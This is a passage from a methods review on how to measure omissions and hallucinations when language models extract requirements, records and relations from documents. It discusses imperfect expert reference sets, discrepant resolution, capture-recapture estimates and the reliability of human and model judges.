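On an open list, a model can miss whole records as well as values within them. *LitCurate* (2026), a system for building scientific databases, used Claude Fable 5, the most recent model in any of these comparisons. A mineral physicist read 50 papers and listed 220 records of how minerals deep in the Earth respond to pressure. The model found 89.1% of them. It also returned about 22 records that didn't match any of the expert's, equal to 10.0% of the expert's total. For values within the records, its recall was 99.4% and its F1 was 97.6%.

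The scores within records look nearly perfect because they cover only records that the expert could pair. Multiplying the two recalls (0.891 × 0.994 = 0.886) gives an estimate of the share of the expert's values that reached the database. If the missed records hold about as many values as the others, the omission rate for values is 11%, rather than the 0.6% suggested by the recall within records alone.

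Extraction becomes much harder when a model must also keep related values together. Tan and D'Souza, in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and the openly available Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. One annotator had listed every statistical association in them, for example between compassion and burnout. Averaged over all the tests, F1 was:

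- 0.70 for a study's sample size
- 0.26 for a pair of associated variables
- 0.21 for the pair together with the statistical method
- 0.00 for the pair with its method, conditions and size of effect

As the tasks became more complex, recall usually approached zero before precision did. Many false associations consisted of true parts. Of 4,430 unmatched associations, 688 (15.5%) reversed the predictor and the outcome. In the two most detailed tasks, 518 of 2,403 (21.6%) linked a real pair of variables to the wrong method, effect size or condition. A judge who only checked whether each name and number occurs somewhere in the paper would accept all these distortions.

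The F1 of zero is doubtful. For the same task, Tan and D'Souza report an average recall of 0.45 in papers with one to five associations and 0.32 in papers with more than 30. Those figures fit an F1 of zero only if almost everything the models returned was false. The decline in recall as lists get longer is more plausible, and it matters for specifications, which may contain hundreds of requirements.

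The researchers also put all the papers from one field into a single prompt, and average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. Processing one document at a time is slower but seems clearly better.

### Requirements and hazards

The study closest to the pump example is *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, by Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026). They listed by hand the requirements in informal descriptions of three robot systems, then asked a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract them. The list was open, as with Chen and Fleming's patents. A judge model compared the two lists and could mark a match as partial if the meaning was similar but the scope differed.

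| System | Reference set | Model's output | Full matches | Partial matches | Unmatched | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery | 19 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 (32%) |
| Guided transport | 26 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 (58%) |
| Factory | 26 | 24 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 7 (27%) |
| All three | 71 | 55 | 24 | 21 | 10 | 28 (39%) |

The researchers' summary figure is that 81.8% of the model's requirements matched fully or partly. This is a kind of precision, so it doesn't account for the 28 requirements that the model left out, and it can be misleading. For the guided transport robot, the model had its highest share of output that matched fully (60%), but it returned only 15 requirements and missed more than half of the experts' list.

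The model generally captured where the robots go and in what order they act, but it often left out the conditions that keep them safe and working, such as detecting a failure or avoiding an endless loop. It missed the limits on battery charge and human fatigue in the description of guided transport, although it identified both in the other two descriptions. Its additions were plausible engineering details that the text did not contain, such as a safe following distance between the robot and a person.

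The 39% is generous because it counts partial matches as found. The prompt also included the researchers' own requirement lists for the other two systems as examples of the level of detail they wanted. However, some of the 28 may be requirements that the description only implies, which an expert can easily write down. The study used three short descriptions and one main model, so its result is a reason for caution, but the sample is too small to give an estimate for specifications in general.

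In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of conditions in hazard analyses from the car industry. Their benchmark contains 3,000 cases, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Each case is a short form with the road layout, weather, speeds and other details, so the models did not have to search a document. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, described the hazardous event, its consequence and the people at risk. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared the descriptions with those of certified safety engineers.

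With the standard prompt, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing the chain of events and its setting. The researchers read through errors by hand and reported, without giving a frequency, that models often kept the malfunction but left out the curve in the road, the slippery surface, the poor visibility or the surrounding traffic.

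In one of their examples, the engineers wrote that the car runs into a vehicle 33 metres ahead on a downhill urban road, while the model wrote that it hits the vehicle ahead on a straight urban road. The model omitted the distance, which was in the scenario. It also left out the slope, but the scenario as printed does not mention one, so the model could not have extracted it. The engineers may have known more about the case than the form contained. The model also added "straight", which the scenario does not support.

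The car industry's safety standard sets the required level of protection partly by how easily a driver could avoid the accident, which depends on details such as the road and the distance. An engineer who works from the model's shorter description could choose the wrong level without noticing that anything is missing.

### Errors that experts overlook

Experts don't notice every error in a model's answer, even when they wrote the source. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. Two experts first wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers, from which the researchers derived 20 types of error. Ten others then wrote 12 questions each about three of their papers. They read the answers first without guidance, then again with a checklist. The table gives the number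 of experts who reported each error.

| Error | Without guidance | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out details | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists easily noticed when an answer misunderstood their work, but almost none checked the references. One noticed an invented citation only because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. In the earlier round, the model had cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone can check such details in seconds, but experts apparently don't think to.

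Some omissions were subtle. When asked how a microphone's performance had been tested, the model correctly named four measurements but left out the sound level, the equipment and the testing environment. The results mean little without these details. One expert worried that a reader who did not know the paper would never realise that an important section was missing. The experts had written the papers themselves, so these results probably overstate how many omissions an ordinary reader would catch.

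No group reread the answers without the checklist, so part of the improvement may come from the second reading. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is long out of date, and its types of error are more likely to apply to current models than its error rates. A sensible precaution is to give judges a list of things to check, including references and numbers, instead of asking them whether an answer looks right.

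### Content lost before the model reads it

Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system searched papers for relevant sentences and gave the model at most 60 of them instead of the whole papers. When an expert asked what type of microphone array a paper described, the model answered that this was not explicitly stated, although the paper's purpose was to describe the array. A judge can't tell from such an answer whether the model overlooked the information or never received it. Both count as omissions, but only the first is a reason to change the model.

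Information in tables is especially easy to lose. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked several systems 93 questions about eight AI papers. Systems that kept only the running text scored 0.36 to 0.63 on questions about the text but 0.08 to 0.23 on questions about tables. Four models that could process images and tables directly, all since superseded, scored 0.77 to 0.92 on the table questions. These models were also stronger, which explains some of the gap. But the text-only systems did much better on questions about the text, so most of their trouble with tables probably came from not having them.

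Converting the tables into text did not help in this test. Another set of systems did so and again scored between 0.08 and 0.23, probably because they kept only the first 15,000 characters of a document (around 2,500 words). A research paper's main results usually come later than that.

Lost content can also lead to hallucinations, because a model may answer without it. On table questions, the text-only systems had hallucination rates of 38% to 85%. However, Hildebrand and colleagues count any confident answer that lacks even one required phrase as a hallucination, so an answer that gives only two of three correct values counts as one. Their rates therefore include an unknown number of omissions.

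A model may miss content even when it receives every page. In 2024, Magnini, Dal Pozzo and Zanoli gave GPT-4o page images of four Italian engineering and regulatory documents (*Understanding High-complexity Technical and Regulatory Documents with State-of-the-Art Models*). When asked for the lists of figures and tables in a 96-page railway specification, the model sometimes invented entries and sometimes left out the whole list. It also failed to mention a green tube and a rail in one of the photographs, but identified both when the researchers gave it only the page with that photograph.

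The wording of the request also mattered. When asked how many tables a regulatory document contained, GPT-4o answered one. When asked to identify each table with its page number and then give the total, it correctly found six. This is a single case with an old model, but asking for the location of every item is easy, gives the model a procedure to follow, and shows the judge where to check.

Magnini and colleagues also asked about things that did not exist, such as the highest value in the fifth column of a table with four columns. GPT-4o answered with a tolerance of ±20% and explained what it applied to. The answer was detailed enough that a person would have had to open the document to see that it was false.

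The judge's copy of a document can be incomplete too. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from climate papers and gave a supporting quotation for each. The researchers then searched for the quotations in a text version of the papers that other software had produced. At their strictest setting, they counted the 7.74% of quotations missing from that text as hallucinations. When they excluded quotations from tables and figures, the rate was 1.44%. They attribute much of the difference to the way the software and the model transcribed tables. Some of the missing quotations may therefore be in the PDF, so a judge should check the original pages before calling a table value invented.

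### How far a result carries over

These comparisons use real documents, with awkward tables, inconsistent wording and facts in unexpected places. This is their great advantage over artificial tests, but it also means that each result depends on the documents and fields the researchers chose. Tan and D'Souza asked the same models the same questions in all five fields. GPT-5.2, working through one paper at a time, had an average F1 of 0.43 in civil engineering and 0.19 in social science. The review of medical applications likewise gives single models an accuracy of 82% for clinical studies and 72% for social science.

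The choice of fields on the form can affect the score even more than the choice of documents. In Sulaimanov and colleagues' test, exact match rates ranged from 89% to 93% for simple categories such as the year, and from 3% to 16% for fields that required judgement or information from several sections. In their statistical analysis, the field accounted for far more of the variation than the article did. Adding a few easy fields to a form would therefore raise the overall score even if the language model stayed the same. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle pump specifications should have an expert extract data from a few of them, because that can't be determined from published rates for sepsis trials or brain scans.

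A direct comparison also can't show whether the experts' list is complete. In the breast cancer study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, 67 of GPT-5's 75 answers left out something the experts had included, but the experts had also left out much of what the papers contained. Likewise, the physicist may have overlooked some of the about 22 unmatched records in *LitCurate*.

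## How often the expert list is itself wrong or incomplete

In the breast cancer study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, most of what the models added to the experts' combined answers was in the papers. The table compares each model's results on the 75 free-text questions with a naive score, which counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains anything the experts had not mentioned.

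| Model | Answers with content the experts lacked | Naive hallucination rate | Answers with a hallucination or distortion | Rate after checking the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 68% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 83% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 85% | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69 | 92% | 7 | 9% |

The naive score gets both the ranking and the level wrong. It puts GPT-5 close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, although neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro invented anything in these answers. GPT-5 Nano's seven errors came from four distinct mistakes, some of which it repeated under a second question. In one, it wrote that a study lacked appropriate controls and called this a critical flaw, but the study had them.

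Some supported additions are minor points that an expert could leave out and still answer the question. One question asked for the most important factors in a study's methods, and the experts usually named one or two while the models listed several. The reference answers also contained irrelevant material, such as descriptions of results in reply to a question about methods, and a model that correctly left this out was scored as having made an omission.

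Elsewhere in the study, the gaps were plainly oversights. One evaluator, a trainee clinician-scientist, searched the papers for internal contradictions and found 13. GPT-5 read the same papers and found only one of the 13, but it also found five that the evaluator had missed. It reported two others that weren't real. When the researchers gave the models only the passages that contained the 13 contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found six more between them. The evaluator therefore found at most 13 of 19 contradictions, or 68%.

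### Gaps in published safety analyses

Reference lists written by recognised authorities also have gaps. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, asked GPT-4o, since superseded, which hazards could lead to which losses in five example systems. The examples came from the handbook written by pioneers of STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier. The handbook's published links between hazards and losses were the reference set.

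For a radiation therapy system, GPT-4o found every link between hazards and losses in the handbook, but its precision was only 50%. The percentages imply that the handbook links 4 of the 16 possible pairs and that GPT-4o returned those 4 and 4 others. The researchers found that several of these false positives were valid links missing from the handbook. For example, the handbook does not link the hazard of exposing a non-patient to unnecessary radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". Adding that link would raise the precision to 5/8, or 63%. If all four extra links were valid, it would be 100%.

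Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Words*, let three senior reviewers add to the reference set during the test if a model or a person had found a real threat that it lacked. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, excerpts from interviews for security risk analyses that an Italian security company had already finalised. The reviewers extended the set in 9% of scenarios for GPT-3.5 and 26% for GPT-4, and in 67% and 37% for versions of those models that could look up relevant documents. They never extended it for the human experts who analysed the same scenarios, or for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the company's earlier analyses.

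The evidence in Esposito and colleagues' study is too weak to support their conclusion that language models can discover risks that people couldn't. The version of GPT-3.5 that most often added to the expert set had a recall of 100% but a precision and accuracy of 47%, which means it never correctly cleared a case as safe. A model that flags every case will sometimes flag a real risk that nobody had listed. The human experts had a precision of 89%, and the two whose profiles the paper gives had three and five years of experience, compared with 15 to 45 for the reviewers. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to flag no more than the old analyses did. Still, finished professional analyses lacked threats that senior reviewers accepted as real once someone had pointed them out.

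### When experts disagree

A reference set is also uncertain if another expert would have written a different one. On the multiple-choice questions in the breast cancer study, at least two of the three experts agreed in 310 of 336 cases (92%). Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.34, which the researchers describe as poor. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

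- alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Part of the gap between 92% agreement and an alpha of 0.34 arises because the 92% includes every case where at least two of the three experts agree. If three people choose at random among four options, at least two will agree 62.5% of the time. Alpha is calculated from every pair of experts, and when they split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees.

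The correction for chance can lower the coefficient much further when most answers are the same. Suppose two experts mark the requirements in 100 sentences of a maintenance manual. They agree that 2 sentences are requirements and 90 are not, and each marks 4 that the other does not. They agree on 92 sentences, but two people who each marked 6 sentences at random would agree on about 89, so alpha is only 0.29. If they had agreed on 46 requirements and 46 non-requirements, the same 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.84.

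The low coefficient is justified in this example, because each expert listed six requirements and only two are on both lists. Scoring one expert against the other would give an omission rate of 67%. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), discourages using overall agreement alone. It recommends separate figures for positive and negative results, which here would be 33% and 96%.

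Uneven answers probably lowered alpha in the breast cancer study too. Ten of the criteria concerned whether a paper helped show that the virus causes cancer, and the experts' totals mostly fell between 0 and 4 out of 10. The researchers instead attribute the low alpha to having only three raters, which gives a single deviating answer a large effect. They replaced alpha with their own measures of how often pairs of answers match. Those measures are reasonable for testing whether a model behaves like a fourth expert, but they don't make the reference answers more certain.

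The experts disagreed most on questions that let them select several options. At least two of them gave the same answer in only about a third of these cases, and sometimes one chose "appropriate methodology" where another chose "inappropriate methodology". The researchers left these questions out of the comparison with the models because they had no usable reference answer, so the remaining scores cover only the questions on which the experts agreed more.

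### Error rates of human extractors

People also make errors on questions that have a clear answer. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviews six studies of how people extract data for medical reviews. In one study, the median error rate was 24% to 26%, including omissions of 10% to 12%, and varied little with the extractors' experience. In another, researchers checked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the data extracted from at least one of the two trials contained an error.

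Error rates vary widely with what counts as an error. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites earlier error rates of up to 31% overall and 77% for outcomes. It compared three reviews of the same eight trials, using the researchers' own review as the reference. According to Mathes and colleagues, the other two reviews differed from the reference in 8% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome. The largest differences arose because reviewers chose a different measure or time point, while inaccurate values made up 8% to 17%. Some of these differences may be defensible choices or mistakes in the reference review.

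Published reports on extraction errors seem to contain errors themselves. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction* mentions a study that found errors in 20 of 34 reviews (59%). Mathes and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as finding errors in half of the reviews, and they give the number of reviews as 42 in their text and 34 in a table.

A reference set should be better than one person's first attempt, especially if two people work on it separately. In one study reviewed by Mathes and colleagues, when one person extracted the data and a second checked it, they made about 22% more errors than two people who extracted it independently. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average.

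The remaining errors limit the score any model can reach. If 15% of the values in a reference set are wrong, a model that extracts everything correctly will appear to have an error rate of 15%. If the experts omitted 11% of the items on an open list, 11% of that model's output will have no match in the reference set. Once models get about 90% of items right, much of their measured error may come from the experts' mistakes.

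### The missing relations in DocRED

Checking a ready-made list is quicker than writing one, but the result can leave out far more. DocRED is a widely used dataset for testing whether programs can extract relations from Wikipedia passages, such as who produced a song. A typical passage has about 200 words and names about 20 people, places and other entities. Any pair may have any of 96 relations, so an annotator who started from nothing would face tens of thousands of decisions per passage. DocRED's annotators therefore started with a list of candidates from the database Wikidata and an extraction model. They had to delete the wrong candidates and add any missing relations.

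Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts recheck 96 DocRED passages, examining every pair of entities without suggested relations. The original annotators had kept 1,167 suggested relations and added 47, for a total of 1,214. The experts' list included all of these and had 3,308 relations. DocRED had therefore lacked 63% of the relations on the experts' list, and its annotators had added only about 2% of those that the suggestions left out.

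The relations that annotators did add were easy to find. In 45% of them, both entities appeared in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of all the missing relations. More than 70% involved an entity from the first three sentences. Huang and colleagues argue that the task discourages searching, because finding every missing relation requires checking all the entity pairs, which the suggestions were supposed to make unnecessary. An engineer who corrects a model's draft list of requirements faces much the same problem.

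The gaps weren't random either. In a passage about the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*. The text mentions all four in similar ways, but the last two are less well known and had fewer entries in Wikidata.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, used better suggestions to fill the gaps. Three newer models proposed relations for 4,053 passages, and at least two people judged each proposal. The researchers also added relations that follow logically from others. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. In the passages used for evaluation, the average rose from 12.3 to 34.7 relations per passage, so about 65% of the relations had been missing. Huang and colleagues arrived at a very close estimate using different methods.

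The new list is probably still incomplete. Annotators accepted 79% of the suggestions in the first round and 43% in the second, but the second round still added six relations per passage. A relation that no model proposed had little chance of being added. There is little sign that the method favours the models that made the proposals. Without extra training data, their F1 scores rose by about 14 points on the revised dataset, and the score of a fourth model, which had made no proposals, rose by 13.6.

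Experts also make errors when they build a list from nothing. Tan and colleagues examined the relations that the two experts had added and judged 293 of 2,057 (14%) to be wrong, compared with 76 of their own 2,067 additions (4%) to the same passages. They were judging a rival dataset, so the real difference may be smaller, but their examples are convincing. The experts had recorded a rugby player's school years, 1991 to 1995, as the years of his birth and death. They had also recorded that Iași is in Moldavia, which the passage does not state. A judge would have called these relations hallucinations if a model had added them. Tan and colleagues trace 19% of the errors to the use of general knowledge, as in the Iași example.

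### Rechecking only the disagreements

Relabeling everything is impractical for most researchers, so they usually go back to the document only where the model and the experts disagree. The experts in the sensor study did this when they accepted values that GPT-4o had inferred, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues did it with the false positives in the handbook. Checking only the disagreements is a good way to tell hallucinations from supported additions, but it distorts the omission rate.

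DocRED shows how large the distortion can be. Huang and colleagues tested several programs, including ATLOP, a 2021 extraction model. ATLOP's published scores imply that it returned about 1,080 relations for the 96 passages. The middle row of the table is an estimate of what Huang and colleagues would have found if they had checked only ATLOP's unmatched output and added the supported relations to the original list.

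| Reference set | Relations in it | ATLOP's matches | Omission rate | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1,214 | about 717 | 40.9% | 33.7% |
| Original list plus ATLOP's supported additions | about 1,473 | about 976 | 33.7% | 9.7% |
| List relabelled from scratch | 3,308 | about 976 | 70.5% | 9.7% |

The partial check corrects the unmatched share but makes the omission rate less accurate, lowering it from 41% to 34%. The full list gives a rate of 70.5%. ATLOP is an extreme case because its training data came from DocRED and had the same gaps. A general language model will share fewer omissions with the experts, but both may still miss the same footnote.

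As in the pump example, adding supported items to the experts' list can only favour the model. Deleting false items from the list can also only favour it, because each deletion removes an omission. Items that both the experts and the model missed stay hidden, as do errors that both made, such as reading a pressure from the wrong column of a table. For the same reason, rechecking the false positives could not have lowered GPT-4o's 100% recall against the handbook.

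Medical statisticians call the practice discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, then use a third test to settle the disagreements. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even if the third test is perfect. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, also reports that the practice biases estimates.

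The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, give an invented example with 3,000 specimens. Judged by the older test, the new one detects 90% of the positive specimens. They then apply a perfect third test to 200 random specimens from each of the four combinations of results: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. Weighting each sample by the size of its group gives a true detection rate of 95.6%. Resolving only the disagreements and assuming the agreements are right would have given 98.6%. This method uses the third test 800 times, while an equally precise direct comparison would use it about 1,450 times.

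The same approach works well for a fixed form. The judge draws a random sample of the fields on which the model and the experts agree, including those that both left blank, and checks each one against the document. The sample must be large enough, because even if 30 sampled agreements contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 10%.

On an open list, nobody can directly sample the items missing from both the expert's and the model's lists. The closest substitute is to choose pages at random and have a new expert record every item on them without seeing either list. If the new expert reads 5 pages of a 50-page specification and finds 2 requirements missing from both lists, the whole document probably contains about 20, though an estimate from two items is very rough. Artificial documents with planted facts avoid the problem but are less realistic.

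### Estimating what nobody found

If two experts work separately, their lists can also be used to estimate how many items both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose expert A finds 40 requirements in a specification and expert B finds 36, with 30 on both lists. B has found 30 of A's 40, or 75%. If B also finds 75% of all requirements, then B's 36 are 75% of the total, which must be 48:

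- estimated total = A's items × B's items ÷ shared items = 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48

The two lists together contain 46 different requirements (40 + 36 − 30), about 2 short of the estimated total of 48. A missed about 17% of that total (8 of 48), B missed 25%, and the merged list is missing about 4%. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 46 to 51.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an item if A found it. In practice, some requirements are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a specification has 40 easy requirements, of which each expert finds 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each list will have about 40 items, and about 33 will be on both. The formula then gives a total of about 49, but the true total is 80. The lists overlap so much because both experts found the same easy items, but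 under the formula, a large overlap implies that few items are missing from both lists.

The DocRED figures show the same failure in real data. If we treat the original list (1,214 relations) and ATLOP's correct output (about 976) as the two experts, their overlap of about 717 relations gives an estimated total of about 1,650. Huang and colleagues' experts listed twice that number. When both lists tend to miss the same items, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

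The estimate can also be too high if the two sides look for different things. The evaluator in the breast cancer study found 13 contradictions and GPT-5 found 6 real ones, with only 1 in common, so the formula gives 78. One more shared contradiction would have cut this to 39, so an overlap that small can't support any estimate.

False items and missed matches also distort the estimate, so a judge should check both lists against the document first. If 3 of the 6 requirements that only B listed are not in the specification, the estimated total falls from 48 to 44. If the judge instead misses 3 of the 30 shared requirements because the experts worded them differently, the estimate rises from 48 to 53.

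## How reliable the scoring is when people or models judge the matches

Missed matches also distort the error rates. If a judge doesn't notice that two items mean the same thing, the experts' item counts as an omission and the model's item counts as unmatched output. In the pump example, 8 of the model's 10 items matched the experts' 12 requirements. A judge who overlooks 2 of those matches raises the omission rate from 33% to 50% and the unmatched share from 20% to 40%. A judge who accepts a false match hides one omission and one unmatched item.

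| Way of matching | Typical error | Effect on omission rate and unmatched share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Rejects the same fact in other words | Raises both |
| Normalised text | Rejects paraphrases, sometimes merges different values | Usually raises both |
| Similarity score | Accepts similar wording with a different value | Lowers both and hides distortions |
| Human judge | Overlooks details, varies in strictness | Either direction |
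| Language model as judge | Varies with the model and the question | Either direction |

### Exact and normalised text

Exact matching takes little computation and always gives the same result, but it counts "0.85" as wrong where the experts wrote "85%". In Sulaimanov and colleagues' test, every model scored 0% under exact matching on a field that the models had mostly got right.

Normalising the text first is meant to remove irrelevant differences, such as capital letters and punctuation, but some of these matter in a specification. Without punctuation, 1.6 bar becomes 16 bar, and without capitals, milliwatts (mW) and megawatts (MW) look the same.

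Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025), in *SEER*, used a strict rule of this kind. They asked 14 openly available models to copy out the phrases that express emotion in transcripts of real speech. They counted a phrase as hallucinated if it did not appear word for word in the transcript, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. On single sentences, the three worst models had hallucination rates of 12% to 16%.

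This rule is strict about wording but ignores meaning. In one of the researchers' examples, the correct phrase is "I would like to state my utter disgust". If a model wrote "I want to state" instead, the rule would count that as a hallucination, although the meaning is the same. The rule also doesn't count correctly copied phrases as hallucinations when they come from neutral sentences, which express no emotion. On longer passages, models marked phrases in up to half of these sentences. The rule suits tasks in which the model must quote, but it would greatly inflate the hallucination rate when a model states requirements in its own words.

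### Similarity scores

A similarity score allows for paraphrase. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Texts with similar meanings score near 1, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which two items count as a match. Raising the threshold excludes more items that only share a subject, but also rejects more paraphrases. "Maximum inlet pressure 6 bar" and "maximum inlet pressure 16 bar" are likely to score as nearly identical.

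High similarity is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write model cards, which describe an AI model's purpose, training and limits, for 48 models from the models' papers and files. The generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the human-written ones, but other checks found apparent errors in 22 of the 48. Some of the highest-scoring sections were nearly empty in both cards.

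### Aliases

Rules based on wording can't reliably recognise aliases (different names for one part), such as Chen and Fleming's "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". The first name gives a technology and a position, and the second gives a function. They may refer to the same part in one patent, where the radar is the only sensor that detects obstacles, but to different parts in another, where a camera detects obstacles and the radar measures the distance to the car in front. A similarity score can easily separate these two names when they mean the same part, or merge "front radar" with "rear radar", which are different parts.

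Unmerged aliases lower precision under one-to-one matching. Suppose the experts list 10 components, and the model finds all 10 but lists three of them twice under different names. Recall is 100%, but precision is 10/13, or 77%. A researcher who treats unmatched output as hallucination would report a 23% hallucination rate for a model that invented nothing. The problem grows when researchers pool several runs, because each run can add another name for the same component.

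Sampath and colleagues also match phrases one to one. They choose the pairing of the model's phrases with the annotators' that has the highest total score, then divide that total by the length of the longer list. If a model gave three names for the only sensor in a patent, it would score at most 1/3.

Merging too freely is more dangerous, because it hides omissions. If the judge accepts "front radar" as a match for the experts' "rear radar", the rear radar is not counted as missing. Patents often number the parts in their drawings, so asking the model for each part's number would settle many of these cases.

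### Checking in both directions

Some scorers check each statement in the output against the document to find hallucinations, and each item in the reference set against the output to find omissions, instead of pairing output items with reference items. Statements that the document supports but the reference set lacks then don't count as hallucinations, and neither do aliases, although repeated names for the same item still need merging.

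Toma and colleagues did something similar in another part of their study. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an older model, to reorganise the text of the 48 human-written cards into a standard template without changing the content. GPT-4o mini split each original card into single facts, and two researchers corrected the lists, which had a median of 69 facts. One researcher then checked each reorganised card for missing facts and for anything not on the list.

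The median card lost 4.5% of its facts completely and 1.6% in part, but the worst card kept only 47.9%. The researcher found hallucinations or misreadings in 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%). The omission and hallucination rates aren't comparable, since one is a share of facts and the other is a share of sections. Checking additions against the list instead of the source works here only because the list covers the whole card.

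Splitting sentences into facts can separate a value from its conditions, so a model that links a pressure to the wrong flow rate could pass both the omission and hallucination checks.

### When people judge

Human judges can recognise paraphrases and aliases, but they disagree about what counts as an error. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked unsupported passages in 660 summaries by ten models. When they worked alone in the first round, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, which the researchers take as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations.

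The annotators sorted the hallucinations into three groups. Benign ones add something true or sensible that the source doesn't contain, questionable ones are open to dispute, and the rest are unwanted. Both the rates and the ranking depend on which groups are counted.

| Summaries counted as hallucinated | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 39% | 44% | 49% |
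| Unwanted and questionable | 52% | 54% | 62% |
| All three groups | 66% | 62% | 84% |

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and all three models are long out of date. Still, the table shows how much the rates depend on the instructions to the judge. An extraction study should normally count benign additions, because the document doesn't support them.

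### Testing model judges against people

A language model can judge thousands of items at little cost, but its judgments need testing. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human labels on chatbot replies about mental health. Three people had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The first two columns of figures below are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

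| Judge and error | Replies with the error | Replies flagged | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hallucinations | about 4% | about 4% | 15% | 15% |
| o3, hallucinations | about 4% | about 3% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5, omissions | about 18% | about 55% | 72% | 24% |
| o3, omissions | about 18% | about 78% | 86% | 20% |

GPT-5 flagged about the right number of replies for hallucinations, but most of the replies it flagged had none. Its overall hallucination rate would have looked correct only because it had about as many false alarms as misses. Its accuracy was 94%, lower than the roughly 96% a judge would have scored by never flagging anything.

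For omissions, both judges flagged far too much. The paper's text gives o3 a recall of 100% and a precision of 18.6%. These figures disagree with the paper's table and are roughly what a judge would get by flagging every reply. The judges had no source document or list of required content, and almost any reply could have included more. Checking whether an output contains one particular requirement is a much narrower task, so these results probably understate how well models can judge extraction.

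Hussain and colleagues did better by having a model score features such as invented names and vague language, then training a conventional classifier on the scores. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions. Individual people averaged 0.54 against the agreed labels, even after the researchers excluded everyone who scored below 0.2.

Model judges also flagged too many omissions when they had the source. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, made 674 artificial French medical reports and had GPT-4 summarise each one twice, once in full and once after they deleted about half the sentences. Two surgeons labelled 90 of the summaries as complete or incomplete without seeing the answers, and were right 95% of the time. As a judge, GPT-4, which is long superseded, caught 99% of the incomplete summaries,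 but only 68% of the summaries it flagged were incomplete.

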